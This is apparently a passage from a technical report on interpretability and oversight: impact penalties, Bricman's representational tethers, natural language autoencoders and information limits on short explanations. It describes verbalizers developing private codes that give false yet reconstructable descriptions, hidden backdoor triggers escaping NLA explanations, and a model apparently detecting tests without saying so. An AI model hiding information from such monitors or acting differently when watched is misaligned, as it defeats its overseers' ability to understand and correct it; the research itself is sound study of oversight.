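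*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) describes how too much caution can trap an agent. The agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and it gets no reward until it reaches the far corner. An earlier safety method scores each action and often replaces any that score below the average for the current state. Unless all the scores are equal, some action is below average even when no lava is nearby. The method therefore blocks harmless actions, and the agent can get stuck in a safe area and never reach the goal.

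Doan and colleagues added a check on whether the agent is in danger. An encoder turns each image into 50 numbers, and the program applies the earlier method only if these numbers are close to those stored for dangerous situations. With this check, the agents learned faster and explored better. However, the earlier method filters actions and is not an impact penalty, and Doan and colleagues did not test whether the over-cautious agents had poorer representations. Their results support only the first half of the argument, that caution can reduce exploration.

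Doan and colleagues also trained their encoder's representation directly for safety. One part of the training pulls the codes of any two safe situations together and pushes the codes of safe and unsafe situations apart. On its own, this part could be satisfied perfectly with only two codes, one for all safe situations and one for all unsafe ones. A second part prevents that collapse by requiring a decoder to rebuild the original image from the code, and they gave it 10,000 times as much weight. Impact penalties contain no term like the first part, because they apply to actions and their results.

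### Does a quiet reward shrink the representation?

An agent that observes a lot may still learn little from it if its reward hardly varies. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney studied this in Atari video games in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a measure called feature rank. They recorded the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, its features, for 5,000 game states and counted the independent directions in which these features varied by more than a small threshold. If all the features rise and fall together, the rank is 1, no matter how many there are. A low rank makes it harder for the agent to give different states different values by adjusting only the output layer.

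Feature rank was lower in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, than in Pong, where they are frequent. In games with rare rewards, some agents' features collapsed almost completely. One agent playing a version of Pong with rarer rewards made no progress until its features recovered. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that several other studies have linked falling rank with worse performance.

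An agent that does nothing because of a heavy penalty is like one playing a game with rare rewards. It earns no task reward and incurs no penalty, so almost every state it meets has the same value. Its features might collapse in the same way, but this is an inference, since Lyle and colleagues did not test impact penalties.

Their results also give a reason to expect a moderate penalty to have the opposite effect. When they made an agent predict extra quantities besides its reward, its feature rank rose, and its score in Montezuma's Revenge improved, though the extra predictions hurt performance in some games with frequent rewards. AUP's penalty varies across actions and states, so an agent that learns to predict it has more to distinguish than one that predicts only a rare task reward.

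### Agents that have to tell more apart

A penalty can require a more expressive representation. In the living-room example, suppose a vase stands in the robot's way on some days but not on others. As before, walking through the vase earns 6 points with an impact of 5, and walking round it earns 4 points with an impact of 1. When there is no vase, the straight route still earns 6 points but has an impact of only 1. The robot needs at least two codes only if its best action depends on whether the vase is there.

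| Impact weight λ | Best action without a vase | Best action with a vase | Codes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Walk straight | Walk straight | 1 |
| 0.5 to 4 | Walk straight | Walk round | 2 |
| 4 to 6 | Walk straight | Stand still | 2 |
| Above 6 | Stand still | Stand still | 1 |

In this example, the robot can ignore vases completely when there is no penalty. With a penalty weight in the useful range, it has to detect them, so its representation has to capture more. If the weight is so high that the robot never moves, its representation can capture less, because it no longer needs to detect vases.

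The table gives the fewest codes the robot could manage with, but a trained network may well keep information it doesn't need. The training method also matters. A robot that learns by estimating the total reward of each action has to separate the two cases at any weight above zero, because walking straight is worth 6 − 5λ with a vase and 6 − λ without one. But a robot that never walks will get little practice at this prediction.

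Much of the extra knowledge can also be stored outside the agent. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) describes agents whose models contain everything they need for their own tasks but nothing about the side effects of their combined actions. A separate program detects those side effects and penalises the agents. The agents have to learn which of their actions to avoid, but they don't need a full model of the damage.

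Other designs let the agent predict side effects itself. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, the agent estimates the value of states in imagined situations and uses these estimates to judge an action before taking it. Such an agent probably represents more about its surroundings than one trained on the task alone. But its designers built in the ability to predict side effects, so the difference would not be evidence that a penalty alone produces richer representations.

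### What a direct test would need

SafeLife would suit the missing experiment, because Turner and colleagues' penalised and unpenalised agents already use networks of the same size. Researchers could show both agents the same few thousand boards and record each network's features. They could then compare feature rank, how accurately a simple classifier can predict from the features whether a nearby green pattern is intact, and how quickly each network learns a new task. They would need to test several penalty weights, because the living-room example suggests that moderate and very heavy penalties have opposite effects.

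If the penalised agent's features were narrower, the cause could be that the agent had seen less, or that the penalty had changed what it learned from the same observations. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two more networks on recordings of the penalised agent's experience, one with the penalty in its reward and one without. Both would have to learn from recordings, because learning from recorded data can itself make feature rank collapse. If both networks were equally narrow, the limited experience would be the likelier cause.

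## Why would anyone penalise the length of a representation?

People who oversee a model by checking its internal states have to read some description of them, and penalising length is meant to keep that description short enough to read. The argument comes from representational tethers, a proposal in Paul Bricman's *Hypothesis Subspace* (2022), a series of ideas for aligning AI that he wrote at Refine, a programme hosted by the company Conjecture.

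### Into words and back

Bricman assumed that nobody will write down human values exactly before developers deploy AI powerful enough to transform society. He wanted a model with concepts close enough to human ones that it could form an accurate idea of what people value and people could follow its reasoning. He first considered translating the model's vectors into patterns of human brain activity. But public brain recordings covered only about 30,000 people for short periods, and nobody can read thoughts from a recording. He judged written language by far the most realistic choice.

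The written-language version works in five steps:

1. The model processes its input as far as a bottleneck layer, where its state is a vector.
2. A translator, which is itself a neural network, turns the vector into ordinary text.
3. Another translator turns the text back into a vector.
4. The training program measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original and how far the text is from real human writing. It adjusts the translators and the model to reduce both distances.
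5. The program may then overwrite the original vector with the rebuilt one, so the rest of the model works only from what the text conveyed.

Step 4 already affects the model, because training favours internal states that are easy to put into words. But a good translation at that step only improves the model's score on an extra objective, which training might sacrifice for the main task. Overwriting makes the pressure much stronger, because the later layers can't use anything the text omits, so the model needs a good translation to do the main task at all. People could also edit the text before the second translation to change what the model goes on to compute. Bricman left open whether to overwrite every time or only occasionally.

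Language models already turn their internal states into text when they answer a question. But an ordinary model's internal state can hold much that never appears in the answer, and its training doesn't require that state to be expressible in words.

### Adequacy and fluency

Machine translations are judged on adequacy (whether they preserve the meaning) and fluency (whether they read naturally to a native speaker), and the two often conflict. Bricman applied both standards to his translators, which turn a vector into text and then rebuild the vector from that text. Adequacy here means that the rebuilt vector is close to the original, and fluency means that the text looks like text people write.

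He illustrated the conflict with a translator that chooses two brain states to stand for 0 and 1 and spells out every vector in binary. In written language, this would be a page of "yes no no yes" and so on. The second translator could rebuild the vector perfectly, but no overseer could understand the page. At the other extreme, a translator could write "It is a quiet morning in the living room" whatever the robot's cameras had recorded. That sentence is fluent, but the second translator could not rebuild the vector from it.

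Adequacy is easier to measure than fluency, because a program can calculate the distance between two vectors. Measuring fluency requires a statistical model of human language, and a capable system might find text that scores well but isn't readable. Bricman measured fluency against a fixed collection of human writing. If the standard followed living people instead, the system could improve its score by changing how they write. But a sufficiently capable model may eventually need concepts that a fixed collection doesn't contain.

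### A thought that fills several textbooks

A translation can be adequate and fluent but still too long, since every sentence of a thousand-page book can be fluent. Bricman imagined that the translation of one second of a model's processing might take an hour to read, or that one of the model's ideas might fill several textbooks. Overseers are limited in number and time, so he suggested penalising translations that exceed a given length.

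He gave no formula, but one that fits his description is

total loss = task loss + a × adequacy loss + b × fluency loss + λ × (words over the limit)

A loss is a score that training minimises, a and b are weights, and λ here weighs length instead of impact. Suppose the limit is 200 words and λ is 0.01. A text of 250 words then adds 0.5 to the total. Keeping the extra 50 words lowers the total only if they reduce the other losses by more than 0.5, so the penalty removes trivial details but allows important ones. Similarly, an agent with an impact penalty can still make the omelette if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

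Bricman conceded that a length penalty limits what the model's representations can express. He compared this to the problems of impact measures, but only in one sentence. The penalty has this effect through steps 4 and 5. If an internal state takes 2,000 words to describe and the text has room for only 200, the vector rebuilt from it will be wrong. Training then favours internal states that need fewer words, and overwriting removes whatever didn't fit.

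Short text can also be hard to read. Bricman said he would find a graduate biochemistry textbook almost unintelligible, although it is in plain English, and that overseers might be like sixteenth-century scribes handed a copy. He therefore added a second limit, which would keep the text to non-specialised vocabulary.

A length penalty alone would encourage technical terms because they save space. "Allosteric inhibitor" is two words, while the everyday equivalent, "a molecule that slows an enzyme by attaching to it somewhere other than its working site", is sixteen. A vocabulary limit alone would encourage long explanations like the second. Applying both limits excludes some ideas that would fit under either one alone. Bricman accepted that the vocabulary limit would confine the system to thoughts that people can think.

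He worried that competitors would not accept such limits and might switch them off in pursuit of radical innovations. His example was move 37, which surprised expert players when AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move takes a few characters to write down, but the evaluation behind it may have no short explanation in plain words. Turner had the same worry about impact penalties. In both cases, developers have the most reason to drop the restriction when it reduces the system's ability the most.

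### The natural language autoencoder

The closest system anyone has built since is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic announced in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with a similar proposal from 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method.

An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The target model is the one researchers want to understand, and its activations are the vectors to be explained. The activation verbalizer receives a prompt asking for a description, with one of these vectors inserted where the code for a word would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages. The activation reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a vector. It contains the model's layers only up to the one the activation came from.

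Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

Suppose three activations are the single numbers 2, 4 and 6, and the reconstructor returns 3, 4 and 5. Its squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3. Guessing the average activation, 4, every time would give squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which average 8/3. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore 1 − (2/3)/(8/3) = 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

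The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output a little closer to the right vector at each step. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training reinforces the ones that lead to the best reconstructions.

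The loss measures only adequacy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They rely on two other parts of the training for fluency.

One is a warm start, which is needed because a fresh copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a word and so writes nonsense. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use there to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as FVE rose, which is similar to Bricman's binary code.

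The other part is a penalty for drifting away from the warm-started model. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word with the probabilities it gave after the warm start. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p(word) × ln( p(word) / q(word) )

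Here p is the current probability of a word and q is its probability after the warm start. Suppose the verbalizer originally produced either "vase" or "cat" with equal probability. If it now produces "vase" 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. If it always produces a nonsense word that used to have one chance in a thousand, the divergence is about 6.9. The penalty is therefore small for adjustments to its descriptions but large for gibberish.

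After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their main parts correspond closely to Bricman's.

| Representational tether | Natural language autoencoder | Standard it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Translator into human language | Activation verbalizer | Both |
| Translator back into a vector | Activation reconstructor | Adequacy |
| Distance between the two vectors | Reconstruction loss | Adequacy |
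| Distance from human writing | Warm start and drift penalty | Fluency |
| Penalty on length | Fixed cap on the text | Reading time |
| Overwriting the original vector | No equivalent | |

The NLA's fluency parts are weaker than the ones Bricman wanted. His standard was human writing, while the NLA's is a set of summaries written by another AI. Writing quality also declined steadily as training raised the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since nothing rewarded good writing.

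### What the cap on length does

The NLA's text has a cap of under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Besides saving the reader time, the cap helps prevent copying. An activation depends on all the text before it, so a verbalizer with unlimited space could copy out that text, and the reconstructor could run it through its layers again. The reconstruction would be accurate, but the overseer would learn nothing new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on activations from passages longer than the cap, so a complete copy can't fit. They suggest that with limited space, describing some of the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does. The verbalizer still occasionally quotes a sentence word for word.

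A cap also gives training a reason to remove padding. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which every warm-start summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it to every explanation. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it used up part of each explanation's 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor. It disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning.

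Bricman's worry about reading time applies even with the cap. At three-quarters of a word per token, 500 tokens are about 375 words, or a minute and a half of reading. An NLA can write one such explanation for every token the target model processes, so the explanations for a 10,000-token transcript would take 250 hours to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript much longer than that, because of the computation required. Researchers instead read selected passages or have other models search and summarise the explanations, and some have since tried an explicit length penalty.

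### Red flowers and blue flowers

Bricman also considered translations that are adequate and fluent but wrong. Suppose one translator writes "blue" whenever the model represents red, and the other translates "blue" back to red. The round trip is perfect, and the sentences look normal. He wasn't sure how serious the problem was. Red and blue have different associations (people rarely give blue roses on Valentine's Day), so the swap should make the text slightly less natural. He thought that a wrong translation scheme that stayed fluent in every context would almost amount to a correct match between the model's concepts and human ones, and he asked for a counterexample.

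In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found something very like a private code in small models trained on made-up stories. Each story had a fixed set of details, so Dingeto knew exactly which statements about it were true. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her at a market with a mirror, yet the activation rebuilt from that description was very accurate, and changing either false word made it less accurate. Codes like this, in effect shared between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, appeared in all five runs with the standard training method.

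To check that these codes were private, Dingeto gave the explanations to a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. Changing a coded word affected the result in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the new one. True statements kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. An outside reconstructor is therefore a better test of adequacy than the one the verbalizer trained with.

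The evidence from larger models is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' explanations, shuffled the points and translated the text into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the explanations for the Claude models seem to work mostly through their ordinary meaning. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs to explain a model with 7 billion parameters, one on normal summaries and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

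| Warm start | FVE after the warm start | Final FVE | Final share of plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA matched the first almost exactly on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims didn't fit the text. Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and that word may have carried much of the information, so this isn't a clean example of a secret code. An NLA trained only on the part of the summary about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the normally trained NLA's claims were also false, and its share of plausible claims had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. The Claude NLAs' claims are more accurate. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes and 24% of those about details.

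Šekrst and Geld attribute the underlying problem to the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the right vector, but a false description can do that too. The fluency parts don't help, since a penalty for drifting from the warm start can't correct a warm start that was wrong. Limiting length doesn't make the text true either, because a false description can be as short as a true one.

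### Limiting an explanation and limiting a model

Anthropic describes the NLA's target as a frozen copy of the original model. Training changes only the verbalizer and reconstructor, and the target never receives the rebuilt vector. A short text therefore limits the explanation but not the target's own representation. Under Bricman's proposal, training would change the model, and overwriting would make it work from the text.

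Suppose the household robot's text has room for two words, and both a vase and a sleeping cat become "small obstacle".

| | What the overseer reads | What the steering software receives | Can the robot treat a vase and a cat differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | Nothing | The original vectors | Yes |
| NLA | "Small obstacle" both times | The original vectors | Yes |
| Overwriting | "Small obstacle" both times | The same rebuilt vector both times | No |

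With an NLA, the robot can tell the vase from the cat even if the overseer can't, and a better explanation would let the overseer do so too. If the program overwrote the activations, the robot couldn't tell the vase from the cat either. The same FVE would also mean different things in the two designs. At 0.7, the explanation for a frozen model misses 30% of the variation in its activations. With overwriting, the later layers would lose that 30% as well. That loss could matter a lot or very little, because variation isn't the same as usefulness.

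This changes the competition problem. Using an NLA doesn't make the target model less capable, so a developer has no reason to give up the NLA to get a more capable model. The method does take computing time. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

But an NLA also provides less safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model. An NLA could miss the trigger, and the trigger would still work. If everything had to pass through the text, a trigger that the text didn't mention could no longer set off the behaviour, unless the translators had developed a private code for it. In Bricman's design, the overseer gets this assurance from the loss of expressiveness, so freezing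 the model isn't enough to avoid that loss.

The assurance also depends on a real bottleneck, and the activations that NLAs read don't appear to be one. A language model has many layers and a separate activation for every token, so information can go around any single vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation suggested that the model was going to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the explanation to be about a mouse and replaced the original activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, but Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. When they instead kept the original activation and added the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions, they got "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

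With the older Claude Haiku 3.5, replacing the vector did consistently produce "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. For Opus 4.6, the plan may have been in another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate. These were single replacements in models that were already trained. A model trained with overwriting from the beginning might learn to put what it needs into the text, or to send it by another route.

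Dingeto tried a milder way of changing the model itself. An extra training term pulled each activation towards a reconstruction containing only what a probe (a simple program that reads information from activations) could recover. The models predicted text as well as before, but newly trained probes could no longer find story details that earlier ones had found. This is the most direct evidence that pulling a model towards an imperfect reconstruction of its own state can narrow its representation. However, the models were tiny, and the reconstruction didn't pass through text. Since predictions were no worse, the models either didn't need the lost details or could get them elsewhere.

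Dingeto had more success with a method called RECAP, which specifies what the activation must contain instead of what it must not. During training, small added predictors read chosen facts directly from the activation, and the model is penalised when they fail. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, keeping 64 chosen words readable raised the prediction error by 0.010 nats (the standard unit for such errors), too little to distinguish from zero. Keeping 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, but the penalty weight was also ten times as large, which may account for part of the increase.

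So requiring modest readability can involve almost no sacrifice, but a developer can also drop the requirement very easily. When Dingeto removed the predictors and continued ordinary training, a new probe's accuracy at identifying which of the 64 words was present fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps.

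## How much can a short representation say?

Bricman didn't work out how much a length penalty limits what a model's representations can express. Counting the possible texts gives part of the answer, in the same way that three yes-or-no digits gave the household robot eight possible codes.

### Counting the possible texts

Suppose a text has L tokens, each from a vocabulary of V. There are V choices at every position, so there are Vᴸ possible texts, and no code made of such texts can distinguish more things than that. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no digit, and telling K things apart takes log₂ K of them. Therefore

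information in the text ≤ log₂(Vᴸ) = L × log₂ V bits

With a vocabulary of eight words, each word can carry at most three bits of information. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the false-summary experiment, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17.2 bits and a 150-token explanation at most about 2,580. Doubling the length of the text doubles this limit, while doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit per token.

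Fluent text carries much less, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and readers can partly predict the rest. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2024) measures the information in a sentence as −log₂ p bits, where p is the sentence's probability under a language model. A word with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a word the model predicts with certainty carries none. If we assume for illustration that fluent text averages 3 bits per token, 150 tokens carry 450 bits. Requiring fluency would then remove more than four-fifths of the text's capacity.

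Penalties on tokens and on bits therefore encourage different writing. A penalty on tokens encourages technical terms because it penalises "the" as much as "heirloom", whereas a penalty on bits favours familiar words because it penalises surprising ones more.

Achille and colleagues give the example of two pictures, one of a red Ferrari and one of a red Fiat 500. When descriptions must be short, the best ones fit both cars equally well. When they can be longer, the best descriptions of the two cars differ, and the method uses the length at which this happens to measure how similar two pictures are. The best short descriptions also leave out random details first, which Achille and colleagues see as an advantage. This happens because describing a picture's structure reduces the error faster than describing random details.

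### The least possible error

Rate-distortion theory, founded by Claude Shannon, deals with how accurately a decoder can rebuild a vector from a text, which counting doesn't show. For each number of bits (the rate), it gives the smallest average error (the distortion) that any encoder and decoder could achieve. The weights of an NLA's two models don't count towards the rate, because they stay the same for every activation.

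The simplest case is a number that follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance σ². Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018), in *Analog-to-Digital Compression*, give the limit for R bits per number:

least mean squared error = σ² × 2⁻²ᴿ

With no bits, the best guess is the average, and the mean squared error is the variance σ². At best, each bit halves the typical error, which divides the squared error by four. An encoder can approach this limit only by encoding many numbers together. If it encodes each number separately, with labels of equal length, the squared error is about 2.7 times as large when each number gets many bits.

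The activations of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 components. If these are independent and Gaussian with equal variances, the highest possible fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 2⁻²ᴿ, where R is the number of bits per component.

| Bits per token | Bits in 150 tokens | Bits per component | Highest possible FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 (any string of tokens) | 2,580 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 3 (assumed for fluent text) | 450 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

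Yet an NLA with a 150-token limit reached an FVE of 0.70 on this model. Under the equal-variance assumption, that score would take about 3,110 bits, or nearly 21 per token, which is more than any text of that length can carry. The NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for the same model, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, has a higher FVE of 0.752 on its training data.

So the activations can't consist of 3,584 equal, independent Gaussian components. Most likely, they vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If all the variance were spread equally over about 518 directions, a seventh of the total, 450 bits would be enough for an FVE of 0.70. Components that aren't Gaussian can also be easier to encode.

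### A price per bit

Designers can set a fixed budget of bits or charge for each one. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, write the rate-distortion problem in the second way, as minimising

bits + β × error

Dividing by β and reversing the signs turns this into maximising

−error − λ × bits

where λ = 1/β is a weight on length. An impact penalty has the same form, with task reward in place of −error and impact in place of bits. The weight works as a price here too, because an ideal encoder keeps adding bits until the next one would reduce the error by less than λ.

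### Which features a short text leaves out

Suppose the robot's activation contains two independent Gaussian features. One is the distance to the sofa, with a variance of 16. The other is how close a vase stands to the edge of its table, with a variance of 1. The owner cares much more about the vase.

Giving the first bit to the sofa cuts its squared error from 16 to 4, a reduction of 12. Giving it to the vase would cut the error by only 0.75. The second bit also goes to the sofa, because it cuts the error there by 3, which is still more than 0.75. Both features then have an error of 1, and the encoder divides any further bits equally between them.

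| Total bits | Bits for the sofa | Bits for the vase | Error, sofa | Error, vase | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

(The half bits are averages over many activations that the encoder handles together.)

At two bits, the FVE is 0.88, but the code contains nothing about the vase. The same rule, which Kipnis and colleagues call water-filling, applies with more features. The budget sets a cut-off, and any feature whose variance is below it gets no bits. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) shows that when the budget is very tight, only the features with the largest variance get any bits.

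A penalty on each bit has the same effect. For a Gaussian feature, information reduces the error fastest at the start, at a rate of 2 ln 2 × σ², or about 1.39σ², per bit. If the length weight λ is higher than this, the best code leaves the feature out. The limit is about 22.2 for the sofa and 1.39 for the vase, so a code with a length weight between those values describes only the sofa. These limits resemble the do-nothing threshold for impact penalties, except that each feature has its own. As the length weight rises, the code drops low-variance features first, however much they matter to people.

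A trained NLA is not the ideal encoder that the formulas describe, but the NLA trained only on descriptions of the last word still fits the pattern. It scored nearly as well as the full version, which suggests that a few high-variance features account for most of the score.

Features that matter for safety don't always have low variance, though. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA explanations to find cases where the model apparently detected that it was being tested but didn't mention it in its answer. They can't check this directly, but references to testing became less frequent in the explanations when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. So at least some safety-relevant information fits within a limit of about 500 tokens.

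Designers can also change which features survive by giving some errors more weight. Kipnis and colleagues describe this for audio, where some tones matter more to listeners. If errors about the vase count 100 times as much, its effective variance is 100, compared with 16 for the sofa, and the first 1.3 bits go to the vase. To choose that weight, someone has to know beforehand that the vase matters. Designers of impact measures need the same kind of knowledge when they decide how much each state of the world should count.

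### Relevant to what?

Tishby and colleagues point out that choosing an error measure amounts to choosing which features to keep, and that the choice is often arbitrary. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps every word, but it may be useless for identifying the speaker.

Their alternative, the information bottleneck, replaces the error with a second variable that the code should help to predict. Call the original data X, the code U and the second variable Y. The mutual information I(U;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing U reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) writes the quantity to maximise as a relevance term minus a weighted complexity term. With λ for the weight on complexity, it is

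I(U;Y) − λ × I(U;X)

Suppose the robot's three digits record whether a vase is in the path, whether the door is open, and whether a person is in the room. All eight combinations are equally likely. Let Y be whether a vase is in the path.

| What the code records | Relevance I(U;Y) | Complexity I(U;X) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The vase | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| The vase, the door and the person | 1 | 3 | 1 − 3λ |

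For any complexity weight between 0 and 1, the best code records only the vase. Above 1, the best code is empty. This threshold can't exceed 1 for any X and Y, because a code made from X can't contain more information about Y than about X. Relevance is therefore never greater than complexity, so at a weight above 1 every code that carries information scores below zero. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) gives the equivalent result for the original formula, which puts the weight on relevance instead. No information passes through the bottleneck when that weight is below 1. The threshold for the empty code is the largest ratio of relevance to complexity, just as the do-nothing threshold for impact was the largest ratio of reward to impact.

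The bottleneck preserves the vase however little it varies, but it discards the door and the person because Y didn't include them. In Bricman's design, the task loss partly plays the role of Y. Because of overwriting, training rewards keeping features that help with the task, even if their variance is low, but it doesn't reward keeping a feature that only the overseer cares about. In an NLA's text, even features that the task needs get no special protection, because the text is scored only on squared error.

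### Length as a limit on computation

When a model works from text it has written, limiting the text's length also limits what the model can work out. This applies to Bricman's overwriting and to chain of thought, the reasoning that language models write before answering.

Almost all language models are transformers, networks that pass every token of the input through the same fixed number of layers in parallel. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. Some problems seem to need steps done in sequence. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a list of n instructions, each to swap two cups. A person would track the ball one swap at a time. A transformer can do the same if it writes down the ball's position after each swap, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass.

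In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compared transformers that write intermediate tokens before answering with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. They proved that a transformer that may write t tokens on an input of length n can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in t steps, and no problem that needs much more than t² + n² steps. To prove the first part, they had the transformer write down each step of the machine. The transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position, looks back to the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote, so it doesn't have to store the tape.

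| Tokens written | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most the problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Any task of tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

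TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input, using ordinary logic gates and majority-vote gates. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a logarithmic number of tokens might add a little power, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proved that it adds none beyond TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results and describes the TC⁰ limit as nearly exact.

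These theorems come with conditions. Researchers believe that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody had proved this when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list a closely related question as open in August 2026. The constructions use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. They also show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The results concern how the number of tokens needed grows with the number of swaps, so a cap of 500 tokens that is generous for 50 swaps may be far too small for 50,000.

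The written tokens have to carry intermediate results. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) considers transformers that receive blank tokens instead, up to any fixed power of the input length n. The blanks give a transformer more room for parallel work and let it solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Repeating layers adds more power. If the number of repetitions grows in proportion to log n, a transformer can determine whether a path connects two points in a network, a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. A developer whose model has a length penalty on its reasoning might therefore recover some of the lost ability by repeating layers, but people couldn't read those steps.

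More recently, *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of minimum lengths for particular problems. It cuts the text at an arbitrary point and assumes that, for each new token after the cut, the model gets only a summary of *a* bits and a fixed number of tokens from the text before the cut.

One problem Tomlinson and colleagues study is deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros. There are only 2ᵃ possible summaries, so if there are more than 2ᵃ possible beginnings of the list, two of them must share a summary. They construct the lists so that two such beginnings need different answers but look the same to the model at every step of its reasoning. The model then writes the same reasoning for both and gets one wrong. They prove that the model can avoid this only if the number of tokens it writes grows at least in proportion to the length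 of the list. They prove similar limits for finding a path through a network and for finding two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a chosen number.

This result and the earlier theorems assume different levels of numerical precision, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Majority vote is in TC⁰, so under the earlier theorems it shouldn't need any written reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow slowly with the input, which is enough to hold a count of the ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a fixed number of digits, a transformer can't solve the majority problem even with a logarithmic number of written tokens.

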